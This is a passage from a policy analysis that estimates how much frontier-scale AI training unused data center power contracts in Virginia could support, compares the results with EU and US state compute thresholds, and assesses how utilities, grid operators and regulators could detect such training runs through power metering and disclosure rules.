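The part in parentheses gives the number of accelerators that the unused power can run. The rest multiplies that number by the computation each accelerator does during the training run.

Suppose a site has a 100 MW contract and a recorded peak of 45 MW, close to the average share for Dominion's data center customers. (The example site in earlier sections peaks at 50 MW.)

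| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unused contract capacity | 100 MW − 45 MW | 55 MW |
| Power for computing | 55 MW ÷ 1.2 | 45.8 MW |
| Number of H100s | 45.8 MW ÷ 1.275 kW | About 36,000 |
| Combined rated speed | 36,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 3.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second |
| Speed achieved in training | 35% of rated speed | 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second |
| Total over 90 days | × 7.8 million seconds | 9.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |

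This works out at about 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP per megawatt over 90 days, so the result is easy to scale to other sites.

### Where the inputs come from

The PUE of 1.2 is between the averages Smith and colleagues give for AI facilities (1.145) and for all data centers (1.45), because much of the unused capacity is in older buildings. They expect the AI average to fall only to 1.136 by 2030.

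The 1.275 kW per accelerator is an eighth of the 10.2 kW rating of the H100 server that Latif and colleagues tested. It covers the server's processors, memory and fans but not separate network switches and storage. With a PUE of 1.2, each H100 needs 1.53 kW at the meter.

Two other estimates are close to this. A comment on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* assumes that 300 MW supports 200,000 H100s, or 1.5 kW each. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, accelerators draw about 40% of the power in AI data centers. At that share, a 700 W H100 would need 1.75 kW of data center power, which would lower the result by about 13%.

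An H100 runs faster with less precise numbers. The comment gives its speed as 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second with 8-bit numbers, and the speed is about half that with 16-bit numbers. The example uses the 16-bit speed. The commenter argues that 8-bit numbers are probably now standard in the main stage of training the largest models, so the example may understate the chips' speed by a factor of two.

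Accelerators never sustain their rated speed through a whole training run, because they spend part of each step waiting for data from memory or from one another. The 35% in the example is an assumption, slightly below the 40% in the comment, and neither figure is a measurement. The 80% utilization that Smith and colleagues assume for training servers would be wrong here, because they count a server in active training as almost fully used even when its accelerators perform far fewer operations than their rating. Using it would more than double the answer.

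The estimate uses a 90-day training run. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* notes that many runs now last more than 100 days. Epoch AI expects run lengths to grow by only 10% to 20% a year through 2030, because developers want to finish one model and start on the next.

### How much each input matters

Every input multiplies or divides the others, so a 10% error in one changes the answer by about 10%. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their values in the example.

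| Input | Value in the example | Less favorable value | More favorable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.45: 8.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.145: 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Power per H100 | 1.275 kW (server rating) | 1.46 kW (from the 40% share): 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.05 kW (measured peak): 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Operations per second | 10<sup>15</sup> (16-bit) | – | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> (8-bit): 2.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
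| Fraction achieved | 35% | 25%: 7.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 40%: 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Duration | 90 days | 30 days: 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 180 days: 2.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

The estimate depends least on PUE and power per accelerator, the two inputs with the best evidence. The number format and the length of the run can each double the estimate, and people outside the company usually don't know either.

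With the less favorable values for the PUE, the fraction achieved and the duration, the same 55 MW would support 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of training. With the more favorable value for every input, it would support 5.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 30 times as much.

### Newer accelerators

The H100 dates from 2022, so an operator filling a hall in 2026 would probably buy something newer. Meta found that its GB200 accelerators deliver twice the performance per watt, which would raise the compute in the example from 9.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> to about 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

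This can be checked against Meta's own site, which uses about 1.8 kW per accelerator. At that rate, 55 MW would support about 30,000 accelerators. Each can perform roughly 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Running at 35% of that speed for 90 days, together they would perform 2.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of leading AI accelerators has improved by 40% a year. At that rate, efficiency improves by a factor of 1.96 in two years, almost exactly the gain Meta measured, and by a factor of 3.8 in four years. The newest accelerators of 2026 might therefore perform about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on the same 55 MW, though this figure is extrapolated from the trend, not measured on any chip.

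By the commenter's figures, Amazon's Trainium 2 performs about as many 8-bit operations per megawatt as the older H100, so a newer chip isn't always more efficient. The estimates below therefore include both H100s and GB200s, which operators have used in large training clusters.

### The thresholds in law

Legal thresholds are set in FLOP used to train a model, not electricity. Rearranging the formula gives the unused power an operator would need to reach each threshold in 90 days.

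| Threshold | Effect of exceeding it | Power needed with H100s | Power needed with GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Sign that a model is "general-purpose" under the EU's AI Act | 56 kW | 28 kW |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk under the EU's AI Act | 5.6 MW | 2.8 MW |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | "Frontier model" under California law | 56 MW | 28 MW |

At the example site with a 50 MW peak, the operator could fill its finished, empty halls with 10 MW of servers. In 90 days, H100s could perform 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and GB200s 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Either run would pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP but fall well short of California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. If the operator used all 30 MW that its equipment can still carry, GB200s would just pass California's threshold in the same time, and H100s would reach about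 half of it.

#### The European Union

The 10<sup>25</sup> threshold counts all the computing that goes into training a model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model doesn't have the capabilities of the most advanced models or, for other reasons, doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it must adjust the threshold when changes in technology make this necessary.

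The same rules require providers to document the computing resources and energy used in training and give that record to the EU's AI Office on request. These duties apply to companies that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. A company that trained a model but never offered it in the EU might have no duty to notify.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Legislators amended the AI Act in May 2026 and postponed several deadlines for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, still lists the rules for general-purpose models as in effect.

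#### U.S. states

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other major changes, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Two 90-day runs on the same model, each using 15 MW of GB200s, would therefore together exceed the threshold.

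Under the definition, operations also count the same in any number format. A developer that trained with 8-bit numbers could reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations with half the power shown in the table, which is 14 MW for GB200s.

Under California law, a developer counts as a frontier developer once it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The law doesn't require it to announce the run. Its main public duty is to publish a report on the model before or when it makes the model available to others. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and give the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

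New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but neither takes effect until January 1, 2027. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York adopted California's 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in March. The state also dropped an earlier condition that the computing cost more than $100 million, which might have excluded a cheaper run of the same size.

Illinois followed in July. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as modeled largely on the other two, and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) calls the scope of all three "very similar". The Illinois law adds independent audits. Of these state thresholds, only California's is in force in early December 2026.

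All of these numbers could change. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition by January 1, 2027, and every year after. It must consider whether outsiders could verify that a developer is covered.

### How large are frontier runs now?

Epoch AI estimates how much computing was used to train published models. *Model counts*, its forecast of how many models will pass each training-compute threshold, lists xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

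The dashboard *Power & grid demand* reproduces Epoch AI's list of the largest runs on record. The table lists some of them, with the unused power an operator would need to repeat each in 90 days on GB200s with 16-bit numbers. The runs' actual power use was different, because the developers used other chips and took different lengths of time. The last row comes from the LessWrong comment.

| Model | Estimated training | Unused power to match it |
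|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 18 MW |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 89 MW |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 110 MW |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 140 MW |
| Largest models of 2026 | About 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | About 370 MW |

The commenter calculated the 2026 figure for Anthropic's Mythos and another model known as Spud with essentially the same formula as above, assuming 300 MW of accelerators working with 8-bit numbers at 40% of their rated speed for three months. Neither company has confirmed the estimate, and the true figure could be higher.

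GPT-5's place in the table shows that a capable model doesn't always need a record-breaking training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes the drop to OpenAI's decision to focus more on post-training, the further training that follows a model's first long run. Including experiments, OpenAI probably still used more compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5. Several smaller jobs spread across pockets of unused power could support that kind of research, even if none were as large as a frontier run.

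Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs draw more than 100 MW and that their power draw has grown 2.2-fold each year. It expects the largest runs of 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 GW. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* charts Epoch AI's data and still showed a maximum of just over 100 MW in August 2026. The chart includes only models whose power Epoch AI has estimated, so the 300 MW in the comment is probably a better guide to the newest models.

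A site with 55 MW of unused capacity could therefore use GB200s to repeat GPT-5's training run in about a month. Repeating a run of 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take about 20 months with 16-bit numbers, or 10 months with 8-bit numbers. By then, the developer's competitors would probably have moved on to larger models.

### A ceiling for Virginia

The full 2025 gap of 4,736 MW at Dominion's data center customers could power about 3.1 million H100s for training. In 90 days they would perform 8.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, more than six times the estimated training compute of the largest models of 2026. GB200s using the same power would perform about 1.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP.

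No one could run this much training there. The power belongs to 54 customers, some of it depends on backup equipment, and 3.1 million H100s would be about 15% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates existed worldwide. The ceiling is useful because one can try to estimate how much each of these obstacles lowers it.

The gap is also due to shrink. Blackwell published Dominion's demand forecast alongside the capacity in the agreements that customers had signed by July 2025:

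| Year | Signed service agreements | Forecast demand | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8,885 MW | 4,149 MW | 4,736 MW |
| 2026 | 9,577 MW | 4,753 MW | 4,824 MW |
| 2028 | 9,815 MW | 5,863 MW | 3,952 MW |
| 2030 | 9,815 MW | 6,992 MW | 2,823 MW |
| 2032 | 9,815 MW | 8,182 MW | 1,633 MW |
| 2034 | 9,815 MW | 9,425 MW | 390 MW |

By 2035, forecast demand would exceed the capacity in these agreements. The gap between capacity and demand will probably last longer, because customers will sign new agreements and some of the growth will come from sites that those new agreements cover. Peak demand at the older Texas sites also stopped rising while it was still well below customers' limits.

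### From the ceiling to a realistic range

The low, middle and high cases below are this reference's own estimates. Each starts from the 4,736 MW gap and subtracts the power that an operator couldn't easily use for training. Only the amounts subtracted for planned growth come directly from a published forecast. The others are judgments based on the evidence in earlier sections.

Customers already expect to use some of the unused power for servers they haven't installed or halls they haven't finished building. To account for this, the high case subtracts one year of Dominion's forecast growth (604 MW), the middle case three years (1,714 MW) and the low case five years (2,843 MW). These deductions may be too large, because some of that growth will happen at sites with new agreements, and a 90-day training run could end before the rest occurs.

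**Reserve capacity.** The high case removes 10% of what remains, assuming most customers contract only for what they can supply safely with one unit out of service. The middle case removes 40%, the share of unused capacity held in reserve at the example site. The low case removes 60%.

Uneven placement strands 5% to 10% of the power at Meta's site, and the high case removes 10% for fragmentation. The middle and low cases remove 30% and 50% because tenants and separate buildings divide the remaining power into smaller pieces.

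The smallest amount of unused power that would be useful at one site depends on how well developers can train across several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that sites with as few as 5,000 chips might jointly carry out a large run. They expect this mainly where an agreement bans large runs and a country tries to evade it. A site would need about 8 MW of unused power to run 5,000 H100s. Epoch AI has sketched a 10 GW run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though it thinks developers are likely to build multi-gigawatt campuses first.

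**Cooling.** The high, middle and low cases remove 10%, 40% and 60% for halls that couldn't hold AI servers without a retrofit.

**Chips.** Five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power. The middle case removes 30% of the remaining power, roughly the share that other companies would hold if Dominion's contracts were split the same way. The low case removes half, because chip owners also have paying customers for their chips, and the high case removes 10%.

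| Unused power left after each step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gap in 2025 | 4,736 MW | 4,736 MW | 4,736 MW |
| Planned growth | 1,893 MW | 3,022 MW | 4,132 MW |
| Reserve capacity | 757 MW | 1,813 MW | 3,719 MW |
| Fragmentation | 379 MW | 1,269 MW | 3,347 MW |
| Cooling | 151 MW | 762 MW | 3,012 MW |
| Chips | 76 MW | 533 MW | 2,711 MW |
| **90 days of training with H100s** | 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 9.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 4.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
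| **90 days of training with GB200s** | 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 1.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 9.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |

The low and high cases are far apart because each combines five assumptions that all push the estimate in the same direction. The real figure is more likely to be near the middle than at either end. With GB200s, the high case would need about 3.5 million H100-equivalents, more than the 2.3 million that Meta owned at the end of 2025. The high case is best read as a limit on what the region's power would allow. The middle case would need about 700,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.5% of the world's stock.

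These totals cover every data center customer in Dominion's territory, and a single run would normally belong to one company. Dominion's seven largest customers account for 72% of demand. If they held the same share of the usable power, each would have the following on average:

| One large customer | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable power | 8 MW | 55 MW | 280 MW |
| 90 days of training with GB200s | 2.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 2.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 9.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |

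In the middle case, a large customer happens to have as much usable power as the single site at the start of this section. It could pass California's threshold but would need several times as much power to match the largest runs of 2026. A large customer could come close to matching them only in the high case, and it might have to link several campuses. Even in the low case, it could pass the EU's threshold, which takes less than 3 MW of GB200s.

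Better information about reserve capacity and cooling would narrow the range most. Removing the discount for either one from the middle case would raise the regional total from 533 MW to about 890 MW. Utilities and operators already have the records needed to settle the reserve capacity question, because a site's contract and electrical drawings together show how much of the contracted power depends on backup equipment.

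## What would a utility or an outside monitor notice?

A data center that fills 55 MW of unused contract capacity with training servers may not have to file anything, but its utility will see the extra load on the meter. Few people outside the utility have access to the meter readings, and the readings won't show what the servers are computing. To identify the load as training, a monitor would need a meter that takes readings much more often or information from the operator.

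### Who can see the load?

Utilities record large customers' demand every 15 or 30 minutes, mainly to calculate bills. Dominion has collected detailed meter data on its data center customers since 2013, according to Blackwell's letter to PJM.

Grid operators often know less about individual customers than utilities do. ERCOT tracks each large load in Texas, but PJM relies heavily on what utilities report. In *Information Is Power*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Maksimov writes that most large loads have no real-time monitoring equipment. After a disturbance, investigators often have to use recordings made near a data center rather than at it.

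Grid operators notice when many data centers change their load at once, as in the July 2026 drop in Northern Virginia. A 55 MW rise over several weeks would be about one-seventieth the size of that drop and much slower.

| Party | What it could see of a 55 MW rise | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | The rise itself, and the site's contract capacity | What the servers are computing |
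| Grid operator | More load on a substation and, in Texas, at the individual site | In many regions, which customer caused it |
| Regulators | Forecasts and regional totals, unless they ask for more | The site's own readings |
| Public | National estimates and company-wide totals | Almost everything about a single site |

Regulators may soon get more detail. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news article from 商傳媒, reports that FERC has approved a requirement for utilities in PJM to list customers of 50 MW or more in a large-load registry. So FERC appears to have kept the registry when it rejected most of PJM's interim plan in October. If the registry counts actual demand, a site that grew from 45 MW to 100 MW would be added to it, even if its contract hadn't changed.

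The public has to rely mostly on estimates. Smith and colleagues model national use from equipment shipments, not meter readings. A Harvard-led study estimated that 403 U.S. data centers use about 82 terawatt-hours a year, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026). That averages 23 MW per site. A 55 MW training run lasting 90 days would use about 0.12 terawatt-hours, or 0.06% of what all U.S. data centers used in 2024, which is too little to notice in any national total.

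Company reports are no more useful for this purpose. Maksimov cites a 2024 review of 13 major operators of AI data centers, which found that only Google published the electricity use of its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly reported data centers separately from their other operations.

### A 55 MW rise in Virginia

Dominion expected its data center demand to grow by 565 MW between 2024 and 2025. A 55 MW rise at one site would be about a tenth of that growth, and nobody could pick it out of the regional total. It would be much easier to see in the customer's record, though how much easier depends on the customer's size.

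| Compared with | Size | 55 MW as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All of Dominion's data center customers, 2024 | 3,584 MW | 1.5% |
| One year's expected growth | 565 MW | 10% |
| Average of the seven largest customers | 369 MW | 15% |
| Average of the other 47 customers | 21 MW | 260% |
| A site that peaked at 45 MW before the rise | 45 MW | 122% |

Dominion's data center demand was expected to grow by 16% that year. A very large customer that added 55 MW would have grown at about the market rate, so its total demand would give the utility little reason to ask questions. Adding 55 MW would have more than tripled the demand of an average-sized customer among the other 47.

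The single site's record is the best place to look. Its monthly peak would rise from 45 MW to 100 MW, possibly within weeks, far faster than most customers fill a site. But a new tenant or a hall full of inference servers could cause the same jump.

Dominion's forecasting also gives its staff a reason to look at individual customers. According to Blackwell, Dominion runs three statistical models for each of its seven largest or fastest-growing customers and combines the other 45 or so into one group. An unexpected 55 MW at one of the seven would appear as an error in that customer's forecast. In the combined group it would add only about 5% to the total, though it would still appear on the customer's bill. Dominion also uses confidential information from customers in its forecasts, so it may know about the growth, and the customer's explanation for it, in advance.

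A utility that notices the increase in power use doesn't have to act on it. The contract entitles the customer to the power, and the utility mainly cares whether its equipment can carry the load and whether the customer pays. An outside monitor would learn of the increase only if the utility were permitted or ordered to share the readings.

Even the utility would notice little if an operator switched its existing accelerators from inference to training, because the example site's peak would rise by only about 11 MW.

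### Detecting training with a faster meter

Kimpson and colleagues designed a method to tell training from inference using only the power draw of a whole facility. It searches for the power swings of a large run, which repeat about once a second:

1. A meter on the facility's supply records its power draw for five minutes.
2. Software divides the recording into overlapping 16-second pieces. For each piece, it measures how strongly the power rises and falls at 23 different frequencies, from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second.
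3. The software looks for a frequency that stands out in piece after piece. A real run speeds up and slows down slightly as hardware heats up or degrades, so the software lets the frequency drift but lowers the score for each change.
4. If the final score passes a threshold, the software reports training. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of recordings without a large training run would pass it by chance.

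In tests on simulated power data, when the operator made no attempt to hide, the method detected every run whose rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% of runs at the largest drift tested. A simpler test that looked for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% with moderate drift.

The result depends heavily on the meter:

| Meter | Simulated runs detected |
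|---|---|
| 2 or more readings a second | Nearly all |
| 1 reading a second | 33% |
| 20 readings a second, each averaged over 1 second | 32% |
| 1 reading every 2 seconds | No better than chance |

A billing meter that averages demand over 15 minutes would combine about 900 cycles of training into one number. Dominion's records since 2013 may be excellent for finding a new 55 MW load, but they can't show these cycles if they hold only billing-interval data. To see them, a monitor would have to install a new meter or get access to faster equipment that the utility already has.

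Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who tried to hide their training. Over a day of monitoring, the method still caught at least 87% of runs that used the most successful tactic. That tactic needed 93% more computing to train a model to the same quality, but they tested this on a model with only 30 million parameters, so the extra computing for a frontier model could be quite different.

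#### False alarms

At a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute recording, a site with no large training run would set off about three false alarms a day, since a day contains 288 recordings. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine evidence from many recordings before flagging a site. With that rule, 3 of 2,000 simulated sites without a large run triggered an alarm within a day. If real sites behaved the same way, a monitor watching 1,400 data centers would wrongly flag about two on the first day.

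At real sites, the method may mistake ordinary work for training, because it detects a regular cycle in power draw and some ordinary work has one too. Large batches of inference, for example, can repeat the same steps across many accelerators at once. The power controls on an Nvidia A100 also produced a slow cycle whenever its load varied. A monitor could record each site's normal cycles before starting to watch it, but that would require access to the site.

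*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) warned that power monitoring alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modeling. At that time, no published study had measured how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues have since reported a false-alarm rate for distinguishing training from inference, but not from scientific computing.

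#### How far the simulation applies

All the power data in the detection tests were synthetic. Kimpson and colleagues based the training data on an earlier model, whose settings came from published measurements of data centers and accelerators. They built the inference data themselves, based on how serving software works, and haven't checked them against real readings. Operators treat measurements of whole facilities as proprietary, so a proper test would need their cooperation or a large cluster that the researchers could meter themselves.

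In the main tests, one training run accounted for nine-tenths of the AI load. If a site added 55 MW of training to 45 MW of existing work, the run would make up only 55% of the site's load. Kimpson and colleagues also simulated shares as low as a fifth, and the method still found every run. However, the other work at a real colocation site could be far more varied than the simulated work.

The method also can't measure how much computing a run has used. A site with permission to fine-tune small models could trigger the same alarm as a site training a frontier model. To estimate the size of the run, the monitor would need the site's total energy use, which Kimpson and colleagues consider only a weak limit when an operator is trying to mislead the monitor.

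Sensors closer to the chips can collect much more detail. Kimpson and colleagues cite a study that used a probe around one accelerator's power cables, taking 10 million readings a second, to distinguish training from other work with 97% accuracy. A monitor would need far more access to use such probes across a data center than to clamp one meter around its supply cable.

### Did British power data show AI training?

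Computer Weekly tried to identify AI clusters from UK Power Networks' published half-hourly readings, which also show average use of about 20% of booked capacity. Power use at the 12 sites with extra-high-voltage connections rose sharply in November 2025 and stayed high and uneven through March 2026. Computer Weekly concluded that the rise came from Britain's first clusters of Nvidia Blackwell accelerators, the generation that includes the GB200, being used to train models.

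New AI servers are a reasonable explanation for at least part of the rise. The best evidence is that Nebius, a cloud company, opened a cluster of several thousand Blackwell accelerators, drawing about 16 MW, at Longcross Park in Surrey in November 2025. Hot weather is unlikely to have caused a rise in November, and the increase was sustained, which suggests that operators were using new equipment rather than running a brief test.

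The data can't confirm that a site is drawing more power, because they show its load only as a percentage of its booked capacity, which outsiders don't know. A site that draws 12 MW and has booked 100 MW uses 12% of its booking. That percentage would rise to 15% if the site drew 3 MW more, but also if it cut its booking to 80 MW and drew the same power as before. Computer Weekly warns that changes in booked capacity can change the percentage.

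The group is also very small, with only 12 sites. If the Longcross Park site had booked 100 MW, a new 16 MW load would raise its percentage by 16 points and the group's average by 1.3 points. A 16-point change at any other site would have the same effect on the average. The sites are anonymous, so readers can't check whether Longcross Park is among them.

Some of the other matches are weaker. Computer Weekly links the fall at the largest sites in autumn 2023 partly to a new Iron Mountain data center in Slough, but Slough is in Berkshire, outside the region that the article says the data cover. The article also links a large spike in late March 2026 to operators drawing extra power so that Ofgem wouldn't take back their unused capacity, but the deadline it cites was March 13, before the spike. If operators did raise their load to keep that capacity, a rise in the data could reflect a regulatory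 deadline instead of new AI work.

The claim that the accelerators were training is even harder to support. Computer Weekly interprets the uneven line as a sign of training and of the pauses when a run saves its progress. A half-hourly average hides the one-second cycle and probably most of those pauses. Inference, new tenants and equipment tests could also produce an uneven line over several months.

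UK Power Networks could find out whether load really rose, and where, by comparing each site's power draw in megawatts with the dates when the site's booking changed. Showing that the load was training would still require a meter that takes more frequent readings or the operator's records.

### Why satellite images help little at a known site

Satellites are most useful for finding undeclared data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because the cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. A 10 MW data center can fit in about 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of U.S. commercial buildings below about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building that small stands out.

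Smaller data centers are much harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test in which image-recognition software found every data center above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones. A 1 MW facility can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or hospital, and a 100 kW facility fits in a shipping container.

Images would show little when an operator fills an existing hall that already has the power and cooling equipment it needs. The monitor already knows that the building is a data center, and even detailed aerial photographs can't show the racks inside. Images could help when the operator has to expand the equipment, because a new transformer or a retrofit for liquid cooling might be visible.

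Power records are more useful for monitoring a known data center than for finding a hidden one. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a steady 10 MW load doesn't identify a hidden AI facility, because smelters, chip factories, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines can look similar. The United States alone had 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, with over 10 GW of combined capacity. At a known data center, the monitor can rule out most of these and concentrate on what the servers are doing. But Koopmanschap and Barten note that monitoring power use requires the utility's cooperation, whereas a country can use satellites without anyone's permission.

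### The NERC alert of May 2026

Grid reliability rules may give monitors more information than AI rules do. On May 4, 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest, on data centers and other computing loads. It was the third Level 3 alert in NERC's 58-year history, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that large loads had disconnected or started to oscillate within seconds, too fast for grid operators to respond.

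The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), asks the companies that plan the grid to collect the following from each computing site:

- its expected minimum and maximum demand in each season, and a schedule for any planned growth;
- the fastest rate at which its demand will rise or fall;
- how much of its load is computing and how much is cooling or other equipment;
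- what it will be used for, such as training, inference, ordinary computing or cryptocurrency mining, possibly with a percentage for each.

NERC also wants planners to treat growth in a site's load as a "qualified change" that can trigger a new reliability review. Repurposing a site, such as converting a cryptocurrency mine into an AI training facility, would also count. The contract capacity would stay the same in both cases, so these reviews could record changes that connection paperwork misses.

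NERC also asks transmission line owners to install recorders that capture how computing sites behave during disturbances. These would record continuously at a lower resolution and switch to a higher one when something unusual happens. Such recorders typically store many readings a second, so they could be fast enough for the method that Kimpson and colleagues tested. However, NERC leaves the recording speed and storage period to be decided for each site, and it wants the data for investigating grid faults, not for identifying AI training.

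The alert required grid companies to acknowledge it by May 11 and report on their progress by August 3, but NERC won't penalize them for not taking the recommended steps. NERC asked about their procedures, not about individual data centers, so their answers wouldn't give it a list of sites and what each is used for. NERC also protects confidential information and sends FERC only an anonymized summary.

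Binding standards would go further. In May, NERC's draft rules for registering computing sites covered loads of 20 MW or more connected at 60 kilovolts. According to Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, the reliability standards that passed NERC's final ballot in October would apply only to loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kilovolts or more. They still need FERC's approval. By the previous section's estimates for GB200s, 50 MW would be enough to pass California's 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in less than two months, so the standards could leave out sites that matter to an AI monitor.

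### Proposals for disclosure

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, has begun to survey data centers about their electricity use, servers and cooling. EIA says it identified 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the Northern Virginia area for its pilot surveys and asked each to report on at least one site. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports a mandatory annual survey, EIA (2026) confirmed that answering the pilots was voluntary.

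On November 27, EIA proposed a national version of the survey. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the survey would cover about 1,400 data centers with at least 1 MW of computing capacity, starting in 2027. The notice doesn't list the questions or specify whether companies would have to answer. Comments close on January 26, 2027.

An annual survey would be too slow to catch a training run in progress. A 90-day run using an extra 55 MW would add about a third to the yearly electricity use of a site that had been averaging 40 MW. But EIA would collect the figure the following year and publish it only as part of a larger total.

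Congress passed a bill on December 1 that requires EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its regular survey of utilities, according to 商傳媒. Collecting the data from utilities could make it easier to check what data centers report about themselves.

Maksimov wants Congress to make reporting mandatory and to require AI data centers to report training and inference separately. Maksimov also wants large loads to follow NERC's standards, which would require them to share their peak demand and real-time power use with grid operators. The arguments are mainly about reliability and forecasting, but separate figures for training and inference would help someone monitoring AI even more than a combined total would.

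### The three figures a monitor would need

Contract capacity, monthly peak and the number of installed accelerators would together answer most questions about added capacity at a site:

| Figure | Who has it | What a monitor would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Contract capacity | Utility and operator | How much load the site could add without a new request |
| Monthly peak | Utility and operator | Whether and when the site added load |
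| Installed accelerators, by model | Operator or its tenants | How much of the load could be AI, and the most training it could support |

Suppose a site with a 100 MW contract reports that its monthly peak rose from 45 MW to 100 MW and that it installed 36,000 new H100s. The monitor would know that the new accelerators could account for the whole increase and perform about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training in 90 days. If the site reported the same rise but no new accelerators, the monitor would have a specific reason to ask what the site had installed.

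A monitor couldn't tell from these figures whether accelerators already installed had switched from inference to training. It would need the breakdown by use that NERC and Maksimov propose, or a fast meter.

Operators object that such figures are proprietary. A competitor could use monthly peaks to tell when a company was expanding, and accelerator counts to estimate how much AI work it could do. Detailed records of power supplies could also help someone plan an attack. A colocation company might not know how many accelerators its tenants have installed, and its contracts may prevent it from asking.

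The burden of reporting is a weaker objection. EIA estimates that its survey would take the 1,400 data centers 12,200 hours a year in total, or less than nine hours each. Utilities already hold two of the three figures.

Maksimov answers the confidentiality objection by proposing that EIA anonymize the data and combine sites before publishing. That would work for national forecasts, but a monitor can't find a 55 MW rise at one site in a regional total. A federal law would also restrict answers to EIA's proposed survey to statistical use, so EIA couldn't simply pass a site's figures to an agency that enforces limits on training.

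A better compromise would be to give a regulator each site's figures in confidence and publish only totals. UK Power Networks releases detailed readings without naming customers, although its data would be much more useful if it included booked capacity. Utilities could also compare each site's monthly peak with its own history and report only unusually large increases. The regulator would see less commercial information, but it would have to choose the threshold carefully, because a 55 MW rise is ordinary growth for Dominion's largest customers and a very large one for most of the others.
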